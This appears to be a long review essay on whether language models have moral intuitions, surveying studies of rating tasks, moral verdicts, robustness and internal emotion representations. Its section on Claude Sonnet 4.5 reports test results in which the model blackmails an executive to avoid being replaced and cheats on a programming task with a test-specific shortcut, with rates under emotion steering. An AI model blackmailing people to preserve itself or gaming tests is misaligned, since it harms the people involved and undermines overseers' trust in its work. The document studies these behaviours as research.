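Colour is sceptics' clearest example of something that words might not teach, and people blind from birth learn about it almost entirely through language. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth to rank animals by size and sort them by shape, texture and colour. The blind participants agreed substantially with sighted people about everything except colour, even though sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. The pattern of answers suggested that blind people had worked out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than simply memorising descriptions.

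In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that a banana is yellow. But both groups inferred that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had learned more from language about how colour works than about which objects have which colours.

If moral reactions are similar, a learner without them could still understand why people avoid Tom and what would win them back. But the comparison is limited. Blind people have other senses and a full emotional life, and they learn by talking with people about a world they share, not by reading trillions of tokens. Colour also differs from disgust, because people can see red without finding it unpleasant, whereas unpleasantness is a large part of disgust.

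### Where emotion falls in the measurements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, had four chatbots from 2023 rate about 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and one with 3,500. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text before post-training, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. On general qualities, such as how good, exciting or easy to imagine something is, the researchers found no evidence in 16 of 28 comparisons that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true in only four of 24 comparisons about experience through the senses and two of 20 about experience through movement.

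Most of the models matched people's ratings of emotional valence, or how good or bad something is, much better than ratings of how far people experience it through sensations inside the body. Valence was one of the models' best results. GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the human average, and all four models' ratings agreed with individual people's ratings more closely than people's ratings agreed with each other. For arousal, or how exciting or calming something is, GPT-3.5's correlation was 0.64. For bodily sensation, ratings from GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini agreed with people's ratings much less than people's ratings agreed with each other, although GPT-4 came close to the level of agreement between people.

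Human ratings in post-training may have helped with valence, so the weak results on bodily sensation are better evidence of the limits of text. Still, the valence result is not surprising, given what Radford's network learned from reviews alone. It shows only that the models had information about human reactions. When the researchers asked what the models themselves experienced, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead what "human beings" experience.

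Learning from images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly for qualities connected with sight, and Gemini improved on PaLM in a similar but weaker way. We can't credit images with the whole improvement, because the models differed in other ways too.

A model that rates words poorly may also still have the relevant information. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings for 2,358 English words, then tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation between the model's arrangement of the test words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. The training ratings didn't include the test words, so the model must already have had much of the relevant knowledge. Some of it may have come from images, which GPT-4o-mini can also process.

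All of these studies told the models which quality to rate, but *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". Each model gave four associations for each of 293 nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory or motor experience, internal states and emotion, social content, and verbal associations, then compared the mix for each word between models and people. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two panels of people would correlate at 0.97. In a second experiment, where half the words were about emotion, no model had a higher correlation, and the estimate for people was 0.91. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer internal states and emotions. Larger models were not reliably closer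 to people.

The same models did far better at rating 751 nouns on 14 named qualities, including emotion and morality. The best reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The paper gives the human ceiling as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best models may be slightly behind people or almost level with them. Even Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest, reached 0.59 on inner and evaluative qualities, although its ratings of sensory qualities had no useful relation to people's.

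Chlapanis and colleagues blame the gap in free associations on training by word prediction, and doubt that more text would close it. But the gap is probably smaller than they measured. They set the human ceiling by comparing two panels of people, while each model is more like one person answering ten times, and one person would also agree with a panel less than another panel would. In the first experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations. All the models had also been through post-training, which may encourage them to answer like a reference book.

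Still, the difference between rating and free association matters for gut feelings, which come to mind unprompted. Someone who hears that Tom opened his neighbour's letters can feel uneasy before anyone mentions emotion. If a model uses what it knows about human reactions mainly when a question names them, ratings will overstate how much that knowledge affects its other answers. Chlapanis and colleagues did find features inside two Gemma models that tracked human ratings of inner states. When they strengthened one of these features in the smaller model, that model listed more emotions and internal states. The model therefore had information about emotion that could affect what it wrote, but when answering freely it used that information less than people do.

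## Do language models reach the verdicts people reach by intuition?

To have moral intuitions in the verdict sense, a model must reach the same verdicts as people on particular acts, including acts its training text did not cover. A model could learn that people find an act disgusting and still fail to judge it as they do. Researchers have put many thousands of cases to language models, mostly chatbots. Base models are a better test of what text alone can teach, but they are harder to question because they may not answer at all.

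### Verdicts from base models

An early test used BERT, a model trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) took the lists of numbers that BERT uses to represent questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the direction along which these lists varied most. Good acts lay towards one end and acts such as killing people towards the other. This "moral direction" accounted for only about 26% of the variation, but an act's position along it correlated well with people's opinions in two surveys. However, the researchers found the direction using verbs they had chosen as positive, neutral or negative, which made a moral pattern easier to find.

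A newer method gets verdicts out of a base model without giving it any correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. Suppose a researcher has a thousand short statements, such as "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat", each followed by the claim that the act was clearly wrong. Each claim needs the label "True" or "False". A program then does the following:

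1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and feeds it to the base model together with all the claims that already have labels.
3. It adds whichever label the model gives the higher probability.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and takes the one with the highest score.
5. It keeps the change if the score of the whole set rises, and usually discards it if the score falls.
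6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, sometimes returning to claims it has already labelled, so that it can correct early mistakes.

The score rewards labels that the model can predict from one another and penalises contradictions:

score = α × Σ log p(label | claim, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

α sets how much predictability counts. Take α = 1 and ten claims that form five contradictory pairs, such as "It's rude to quit a job with no notice" and "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". If the labels follow ordinary moral opinion, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9, for a score of 10 × log 0.9 = −1.05. If the labels are consistent but follow no pattern, it might give each one 0.5, for a score of −6.93. If every claim is labelled "True", it might give each label 0.99, which makes the first term only −0.10, but the five contradictions lower the score to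 −5.10.

The program occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, because otherwise it could get stuck with its random starting labels. It keeps a change that lowers the score by one point with probability exp(−1/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. This probability is 37% when T is 1 and practically zero when T is 0.1.

This procedure does not use people's answers. The researcher gives a hint by wording the claims in moral terms, but this helps only if the model can already apply those terms. To show the limits of the method, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the base model had not learned to connect good poetry with the sun. So when ICM recovers people's moral labels, the model must already have learned something close to the distinction people draw. *Self-Improvement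 as Coherence Optimization* (2026) classes the overall method as semi-supervised because the search uses no outside labels but relies on a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to four base models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They used 2,024 yes-or-no items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on everyday conduct. They also used 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS, a benchmark that crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain helped to write. ETHICS consists of fairly clear cases, because its makers discarded items on which the crowdworkers disagreed too much.

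When the researchers asked the models directly, the smaller Llama barely beat guessing on Norm Bank, and the larger one agreed with the human labels about 75% of the time. With ICM, all four models reached at least 81%. They did better than the chatbot versions of the same models, even when those were given labelled examples, and they matched or beat models that the researchers had trained on human labels. So on this test, people's labels added little to what the models had learned in pretraining.

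ICM raised the smaller Llama's score from 65% to 86% and Mistral's from 67% to 96% on the commonsense part of ETHICS, which includes the expired meat example. The smaller Llama's score rose from about 58% to 80% on the parts about duty and justice. Every model did worst on the "utilitarian" part, where the smaller Llama and Mistral reached only 60% and the larger Llama 82%.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this weakness to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but their own example suggests that the models were weakest at comparing two mild pleasures. The task is to say which of two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother is more pleasant, one in which he giggles whenever he is caught or one in which he gets tired enough to nap without whining. A sceptic could fairly say that never having enjoyed anything should be the greatest handicap in comparisons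 like this. But such pairs are also harder to judge than feeding bad meat to a dog, and the larger Llama still agreed with people on four out of five.

The models also labelled statements about the human rights of 213 groups of people. With ICM they failed to affirm a right 4.1% of the time, compared with 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chatbots when the researchers asked directly. Some of these failures are not moral mistakes, because half of the statements describe the world as it is, and "people from North Korea have the right to leave their country" is false as a description. The failure rate was much lower for versions that said people "should have" the right.

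The results on Norm Bank and ETHICS are good evidence that a network can learn people's verdicts on clear everyday cases from text. The evidence isn't perfectly clean, because web text collected in recent years includes chatbot answers, which people's ratings helped to shape.

### Harmless taboos

A model might learn to condemn cruelty and cheating from rules that people state openly. Taboo acts that hurt nobody are a harder test, because people often condemn them but struggle to say why. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* presented stories about such acts to three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. Their verdicts resembled people's, but they condemned the acts slightly less and were slightly less inclined to favour stopping them. The models' ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted their verdicts, but their ratings of how harmful it was did not.

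Haidt, Koller and Dias had found a similar pattern in people in 1993, when discomfort predicted verdicts better than beliefs about harm did. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because psychologists have discussed these stories for three decades and the training text probably includes both the stories and the finding. A person who says that the meal would bother her may also be reporting a reaction that came before her verdict, while a chatbot's two ratings might both come from what it has learned about how people talk about eating pets. The ratings would then correlate even if neither influenced the other.

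The models' leniency is weak evidence that their verdicts differ from people's, because many adults in the 1993 study were also lenient about the dog story. Post-training may also have made the models reluctant to criticise what people do in private.

In a second study, GPT-5 could carry out tasks for a user. It consistently condemned the taboo acts, but often helped when the user asked it to make one of them possible. In a control scenario where the user stated a malicious purpose, it always refused. The study presents GPT-5's help with acts it condemned as a gap between judgement and action. Anyone who thinks a real intuition moves a person to act therefore has a reason to doubt that GPT-5 had one. But people also help with things they dislike, as when a librarian fetches a reader a book on stuffing dead pets despite being repelled by it. Since developers train assistants to carry out harmless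 requests, we can't tell from this result whether GPT-5 had no inclination to refuse or had one that post-training overrode.

A media release from Harvard's Ash Center describes a different mismatch, in which four leading models reported feeling conflicted about difficult ethical trade-offs but then made decisive choices. A chatbot's description of its own attitude may therefore be a poor guide to its later choices.

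### Changes that should make no difference

Someone who thinks the surgeon must not kill the healthy man will think so whether the question labels that option "Case 1" or "(A)". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested whether the same is true of chatbots, using scenarios from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto had reported in an earlier study that chatbots mostly shared human preferences, such as saving more lives and saving people before pets.

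Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program had distributed the options unevenly. For example, the larger group was in Case 1 about three times as often as in Case 2, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to care how many people were in each group. One model, Llama 2 7B, did depend heavily on the labels. When the researchers replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

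The researchers then balanced the scenarios and asked each question in 16 ways that should not affect the answer, for example by swapping the order of the options or adding a question mark. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, was the most consistent, but it made the same choice all 16 times in only 12.6% of scenarios. Llama 3 8B did so in 1.3%, and Llama 2 7B in none. This is a demanding standard, since a model that chose at random would meet it in about one in 33,000 scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B was far from random, but in most scenarios its choice changed at least once because of differences in wording that people would consider irrelevant.

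The model's consistency also varied with what was at stake. The researchers used scenarios that differed in only one respect and counted an answer as unstable unless the model made the same choice in all three versions of the question. Random choices would be unstable 75% of the time.

| Difference between the two groups | Unstable answers, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| People or pets | 16% |
| More or fewer lives | 22% |
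| Higher or lower social status | 45% |
| Physically fit or not | 59% |
| Young or old | 59% |
| Women or men | 70% |

Some of this instability may not be a failure, since a person deciding whether a car should kill a man or a woman might well choose at random. Age is different, because people in the original survey clearly preferred to save the young. When one option spared everyone, the models reliably chose it in every wording. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. This seems too strong for the 70B model, which consistently preferred saving people over pets, but its other preferences were too unstable to count as intuitions in the verdict sense.

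These models date from 2024 or earlier, but somewhat newer ones have related problems. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, analysed 129,156 judgements by four chatbots, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the same conflict was told from a different point of view. Verdicts were unstable mostly in ambiguous cases. Changing the narrator is also less trivial than changing a label, since readers reasonably respond differently to someone who confesses and someone who complains.

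*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that material unrelated to the moral question can also sway chatbots' judgments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) induced emotions in seven models. Positive emotions made the models rate acts as more acceptable, and negative emotions had the opposite effect. These shifts reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts and were smaller in more capable models.

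Disgust unrelated to the act has little or no reliable effect on people's verdicts. So a model that changes a fifth of its verdicts because of an emotion with no bearing on the act is less like a person than a model whose verdicts stay the same, although the changes may look like the human pattern in Haidt's theory, where feelings drive verdicts.

### Changes that matter to people

A model could also be too rigid. People think differently about breaking a rule when the person in danger is their own child, and a model with human intuitions should too. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 dilemmas in which following a moral rule has a downside, and made small changes to the descriptions while leaving the options the same. In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Some changes spelled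 out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life. Others described the victims' suffering vividly, with details such as "terrified screams", and others turned strangers into "your family".

They gave these dilemmas to 22 post-trained models, 60 times each, varying the wording and the order of the options so that a bias toward one label could not explain the results. Most models followed the rule in the original version. In the changed versions, they were typically 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it.

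The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People moved in the same direction and by similar amounts: 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for stated benefits. But most models responded most strongly to stated benefits, the change that moved people least, possibly because this version puts the argument into words, whereas "your family" relies on the reader to feel the difference. Models also used emotion less than people did in the free-association study by Chlapanis and colleagues when no question mentioned emotion.

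The models were also poor at matching which dilemmas moved people. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation between its shifts and people's was 0.50 for vivid suffering, 0.40 for stated benefits and 0.28 for family. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 0.20, 0.40 and 0.09. With no more than 20 dilemmas to compare, a correlation below about 0.45 isn't reliably different from zero, so a larger survey might find a closer match or none.

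Other researchers have tested models on newly written cases. In a 2024 study described in MINT's review *Language Model Moral Competence*, Fränken and colleagues generated dilemmas from templates. Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged a harm less permissible when it was the means to a good result than when it was a side effect. This is the distinction that separates the surgeon from the bystander who diverts the trolley. The models also distinguished avoidable harm from harm that would have happened anyway.

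Most test cases are easier than real life because someone has already picked out the facts that matter. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov and colleagues call the ability to find those facts moral sensitivity. On ready-made stories from published collections, the models they tested generally outperformed people without training in ethics. On new stories that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. This is a serious problem for the claim that models have moral intuitions, because an adult who sees Tom opening his neighbour's letters usually notices what is wrong without help.

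### What post-training adds

People tend to think it is worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chatbots with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The chatbots gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and favoured inaction more strongly than people did when following a rule conflicted with achieving a better overall outcome. *A moral Turing test* also found that a model's departures from utilitarian answers mirrored people's, and that GPT-3.5's may have been larger.

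In a second study, Cheung and colleagues found a bias that people did not share. Every chatbot they tested except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", regardless of how the question was worded. Such a chatbot might answer "no" to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?", and so give opposite advice. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

A human intuition can also depend on phrasing, as it did in Petrinovich and O'Neill's 1996 trolley study, but a general preference for "no" is not a moral intuition. To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments (Dolan 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). They concluded that the biases probably came from the training that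 turns a base model into a chatbot. If so, the biases are little evidence of what a model can learn from text.

The same caution applies to broader surveys of chatbots' values. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a wide range of models a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, in which Haidt and others sort moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from each other and from a representative human sample, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Learning more from text may have moved the models away from human intuitions, but so may post-training, which is usually more elaborate for newer and more capable models. The questionnaire can't separate the two effects. However, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models matched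 people's values more closely.

### Memory

The risk that a model is repeating remembered answers is obvious with the dog story and the trolley cases, but it also affects the base-model results. ETHICS has been public since 2020, and Norm Bank reuses some of its items. Some of the longer ETHICS cases come from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen used, where readers post their verdicts under each case.

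The ICM results make it unlikely that the models were only recalling answers. All four parts of ETHICS were published together, so a model that had memorised the benchmark should have done well on all of them, but Mistral scored 96% on one part and only 60% on another. Memory may still have helped with the Reddit cases, and a model can also learn from items very similar to a test item without having seen the item itself.

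Each of the main studies deals with part of the problem:

| Study | Models | Could the cases be in the training text? |
|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Base | Yes, both collections are public |
| *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* | Post-trained | Yes, stories like these have been in print since 1993 |
| Oh and Demberg | Post-trained | The format is well known, but most exact combinations are probably new |
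| Sauter and Schirmer | Post-trained | The original dilemmas could be, but the changed versions are probably new |

Testing a base model rules out the possibility that human ratings directly shaped its verdicts, and using new cases rules out simple recall. Small changes to a familiar case can also help detect recall, because a model that relied on memory would tend to repeat the old verdict where people would give a different one. None of the four studies tests a base model on cases it could not have read.

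Such a test is feasible with OLMo, since anyone can search the text it learned from. Researchers could write several hundred pairs of new stories that differ in one detail. In one version, a car kills a family's goat and the family eats it. In the other, the family kills a neighbour's goat to eat it. The researchers would ask people for their verdicts on both versions and use ICM to get the base model's. If the model's verdicts changed where people's did, and stayed the same when only the labels or the order of the options changed, neither memory nor human ratings would explain the agreement well.

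## Does anything inside a model do the work of a gut feeling?

A model has moral intuitions in the role sense only if an internal state affects its verdicts the way a gut feeling affects a person's.

Suppose Maria sees Tom open his neighbour's letters. She feels uneasy at once, before she has thought of a reason. The unease marks the torn envelopes and the neighbour's absence as what matters, and it keeps her attention on Tom. It makes her want to leave when he sits down beside her, and it lasts for a while even if a friend argues against every reason she gives. A state in a network might have some of these features and not others, so it makes sense to look for each one separately.

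### Speed

A network does about the same amount of computation for every token, but it can vary how much it writes before it answers. Many assistants now have a thinking mode, in which they first write a chain of thought, text that works through the problem. Without this mode, the answer comes straight after the question.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that the human brain contains a network that completes patterns much as a language model does. In their account, the same network produces both intuition, which is an immediate response, and deliberation, which is a long chain of thought. They illustrate this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind immediately as the price of the ball, but working through the steps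 gives the right answer, 5 cents, since $0.05 + $1.05 = $1.10.

The theory also explains moral dumbfounding without appealing to feelings. Someone who has just learned a rule remembers it as a sentence and can quote it. After enough repetition, the rule becomes part of the network's connections, where it guides her responses even if she can no longer put it into words. By then, arguments have little effect on it. If this is right, premise 2 is doubtful, because people could have intuitions that depend on practised patterns rather than on affect.

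But Leibo and colleagues use language models as a template for a theory of people, and their proposal is not an experiment on people or models. It is also too broad to be an account of gut feelings, because it also covers recalling facts. "Paris" comes to mind just as quickly when someone asks for the capital of France, and few people have a gut feeling about that.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) measured how much a chain of thought changes models' verdicts. He gave five models 100 scenarios, each three times with thinking off and three times with it on, and compared the majority verdicts. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reasons, so with thinking off, a model gave its verdict before it had written any reasons. Each model also had to say which ethical theory it had applied, such as utilitarianism or care ethics.

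| Model | Average length of thinking, in tokens | Verdict changed | Stated theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In every model, thinking changed the stated theory more often than the verdict. This resembles Haidt's picture, in which the verdict stays the same while the justification varies. But the models chose between two verdicts and six theories, so random variation alone would change the theory more often. When Madur repeated a question without changing the setting, the verdict varied in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the theory in 4 to 22. Much of the apparent effect of thinking could be such noise.

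Thinking had more effect where the models disagreed. In 21 scenarios, the five models' instant verdicts were not unanimous. With thinking on, the average number of model pairs that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. In four other scenarios, the models agreed unanimously without thinking but not with it. Madur warns that the increase in agreement would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made.

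The study has other limits. Madur wrote the scenarios himself, and many resemble famous cases that the models had probably read about. Gemini still does a little reasoning at its lowest setting. Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two, so its stable verdicts are weak evidence of how longer deliberation would affect them.

Still, these models could give a verdict before writing any reasoning, and they usually kept it. This meets the speed requirement, but a program that looked up stored answers would meet it too.

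### Marking what matters

A gut feeling also has to pick out the morally important features of a case. When a network processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions and check whether stories about one moral concern lie in a consistent direction from other stories.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looked for such directions in seven base models and the chatbot version of each. Following moral foundations theory, the researchers studied five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each and calculated

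direction for care = average activations for care scenarios − average activations for the comparison scenarios

and likewise for the other four. They then gave the models posts from Reddit that people had labelled by moral concern, and measured how far the activations for each post lay along each direction. The models saw only the posts, with no labels and no moral question.

In all seven base models, all five directions separated the relevant posts from comparison material. Pretraining had therefore produced some sensitivity to these concerns without human ratings. The separation was slight at the low end, though. The researchers report that every case scored above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also used the layer that gave the clearest result in each case, which inflates the scores.

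Post-training made the direction for care more distinct in the smaller Llama 3.1 model, but made the directions for all five concerns less distinct in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. In the Llama model, the posts fell on the wrong side of the comparison material in 33% of layers before post-training and 4% afterwards. The researchers conclude that post-training rewires an existing moral structure.

To find out whether the directions affect what a model writes, the researchers used steering. This means adding a direction to the activations while the network is running:

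new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A negative strength pushes the activations the opposite way. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, steering raised or lowered the model's scores on a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the strength. Half of these combinations involved base models, so the directions can influence answers even in a model without post-training.

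The results on the posts are the better evidence of marking, because nobody asked the models to look for anything moral. But a direction that distinguishes betrayal from cruelty could be little more than a label for the topic. The questionnaire asks what matters morally, and steering could raise a model's score for loyalty just by making that topic more prominent. A gut feeling about Tom also counts against what he did. To show that one of these directions does that, researchers would have to steer a model while it judged particular acts and find that its verdicts changed.

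### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for states that come closer to affect. They began with 171 emotion words, including "disgusted", "guilty" and "indignant". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. They told it not to use the word or a direct synonym, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

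The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, then removed the patterns that accounted for most of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues. This left one direction, or vector, for each emotion. The vectors differed mainly in valence and secondarily in arousal. This did not surprise the researchers, since the emotion words alone might show a similar pattern.

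The vectors also responded to situations where nobody named an emotion. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, especially just before the model's reply. The user was cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger, not the user's mood. This resembles how a gut feeling marks what matters, although the danger here is medical rather than moral.

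One of their examples is more clearly moral. A user asked for ways to increase engagement among young, low-income players who already spent heavily on a game of chance. The "angry" vector was active while the model worked out whom this would exploit, and less active once it refused. Kauppinen would call anger on behalf of strangers a moral response if it came with the expectation that others would share it. But the researchers picked this example from transcripts with unusually high vector activity, and the activity may have accompanied the refusal without contributing to it. A causal link is at least plausible, because earlier work they mention by Zou and colleagues found that steering a model with emotion directions changed how often it refused requests.

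### From emotion concepts to conduct

A gut feeling also pushes a person to act, but a model's stated judgement need not affect what it does. GPT-5 helped users with taboo acts that it condemned, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that some of 13 models gave high-minded justifications that did not fit the actions they chose. Steering is a more direct test because it changes an internal state without changing the question.

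Sofroniew and colleagues first measured the model's stated preferences among 64 activities. They presented the activities in pairs and converted the model's choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that made the "blissful" vector more active tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that made the "hostile" vector more active tended to score lower (−0.74).

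The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had been equally likely to be chosen, the model would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, how well a vector predicted preferences correlated strongly with how far it shifted them (0.85). So these states help to determine what the model chooses, at least when someone strengthens them artificially.

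The most striking results come from two tests of misconduct. In one, the model works as an email assistant called Alex in a fictional office. It learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. In the other, the model must write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than any honest solution can. It can cheat with a shortcut that works only for lists like the ones in the test. The table shows how often the model did wrong when the researchers steered it with a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the usual size of the activations.

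| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

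In the researchers' programming example, the model steered towards "desperate" showed no sign of desperation in what it wrote. It examined the tests, noticed a pattern and wrote the shortcut. The state affected what the model did without appearing among its stated reasons, as Haidt thinks gut feelings often do in people. Steering the model away from "calm" did leave traces in its writing, including outbursts in capital letters.

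Valence alone cannot explain these effects, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common. A little steering towards anger made blackmail more common, but with a lot of it the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

Desperation is a reaction to one's own predicament, so its effects are not evidence of moral disapproval. The result for nervousness is more relevant. Without steering, the model usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail, even when it went ahead. When the researchers suppressed the "nervous" vector, it blackmailed more often, expressed few moral reservations and confidently argued that it was in the right. This resembles Damasio's account of a bodily signal that warns people away from a bad choice, and Blair's idea that people with shallow emotions are less inhibited from harming others. But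 nervousness can also be fear of being caught, and this experiment doesn't separate that from moral unease.

These tests are also artificial. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Outside researchers cannot repeat the steering on the same model because Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameters.

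### What came from pretraining

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has had a lot of post-training, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about text-only models. Sofroniew and colleagues think the emotion vectors come largely from pretraining, partly because the same vectors respond to the user, the assistant and people in stories. When the researchers replaced the human and the assistant in their test dialogues with two unnamed people, they found nearly the same directions.

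They also applied the vectors to the base model. Its pattern of emotional activity just before a reply correlated with that of the finished assistant at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made the "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" vectors more active and the "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" ones less active. This shift was similar for both kinds of prompt.

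The base model also ranked the 64 activities in much the same order as the finished assistant, except that post-training consistently made the model less willing to choose harmful activities and others that conflicted with its intended conduct. So the general link between emotion and preference seems to predate post-training, but post-training added some of the reluctance to do wrong. This makes Claude weaker evidence that text alone produces moral motivation.

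The base model is also an imperfect example of text-only training, because Claude processes images and some of that ability may come from its early training. The blackmail and cheating experiments steered post-trained models, so they show what emotion vectors can do in an assistant. But a network that has only learned to continue text has no settled role to act from. Steering it towards "desperate" might make it write about a desperate blackmailer or a desperate victim, depending on the story.

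### Emotion in the story

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* reports that positive emotions make models more lenient and negative ones make them harsher, but the researchers put the emotion into the text and did not alter the models' activations. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 4,678 disputed situations from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen used, attaching an emotion to the narrator in each. For example, "Buying a purebred puppy" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version and "Feeling remorse" in the other.

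Adding a positive emotion to the situations raised one small model's ratings by an average of 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a negative emotion lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings shifted by only +0.12 and −0.24. Four people who rated 100 of the situations showed no such pattern. Their ratings averaged 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one.

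A model could react to these versions without being in any emotional state itself. The narrator's remorse suggests that he knows he did something wrong, and his relief may suggest that he expected to be caught. The models' ratings fit this reading. They were more lenient when he felt remorse and harsher when he felt relief, contrary to the general pattern. This is a reasonable way to judge a narrator, but the ratings show how the models assess him, not how their own states affect their judgement.

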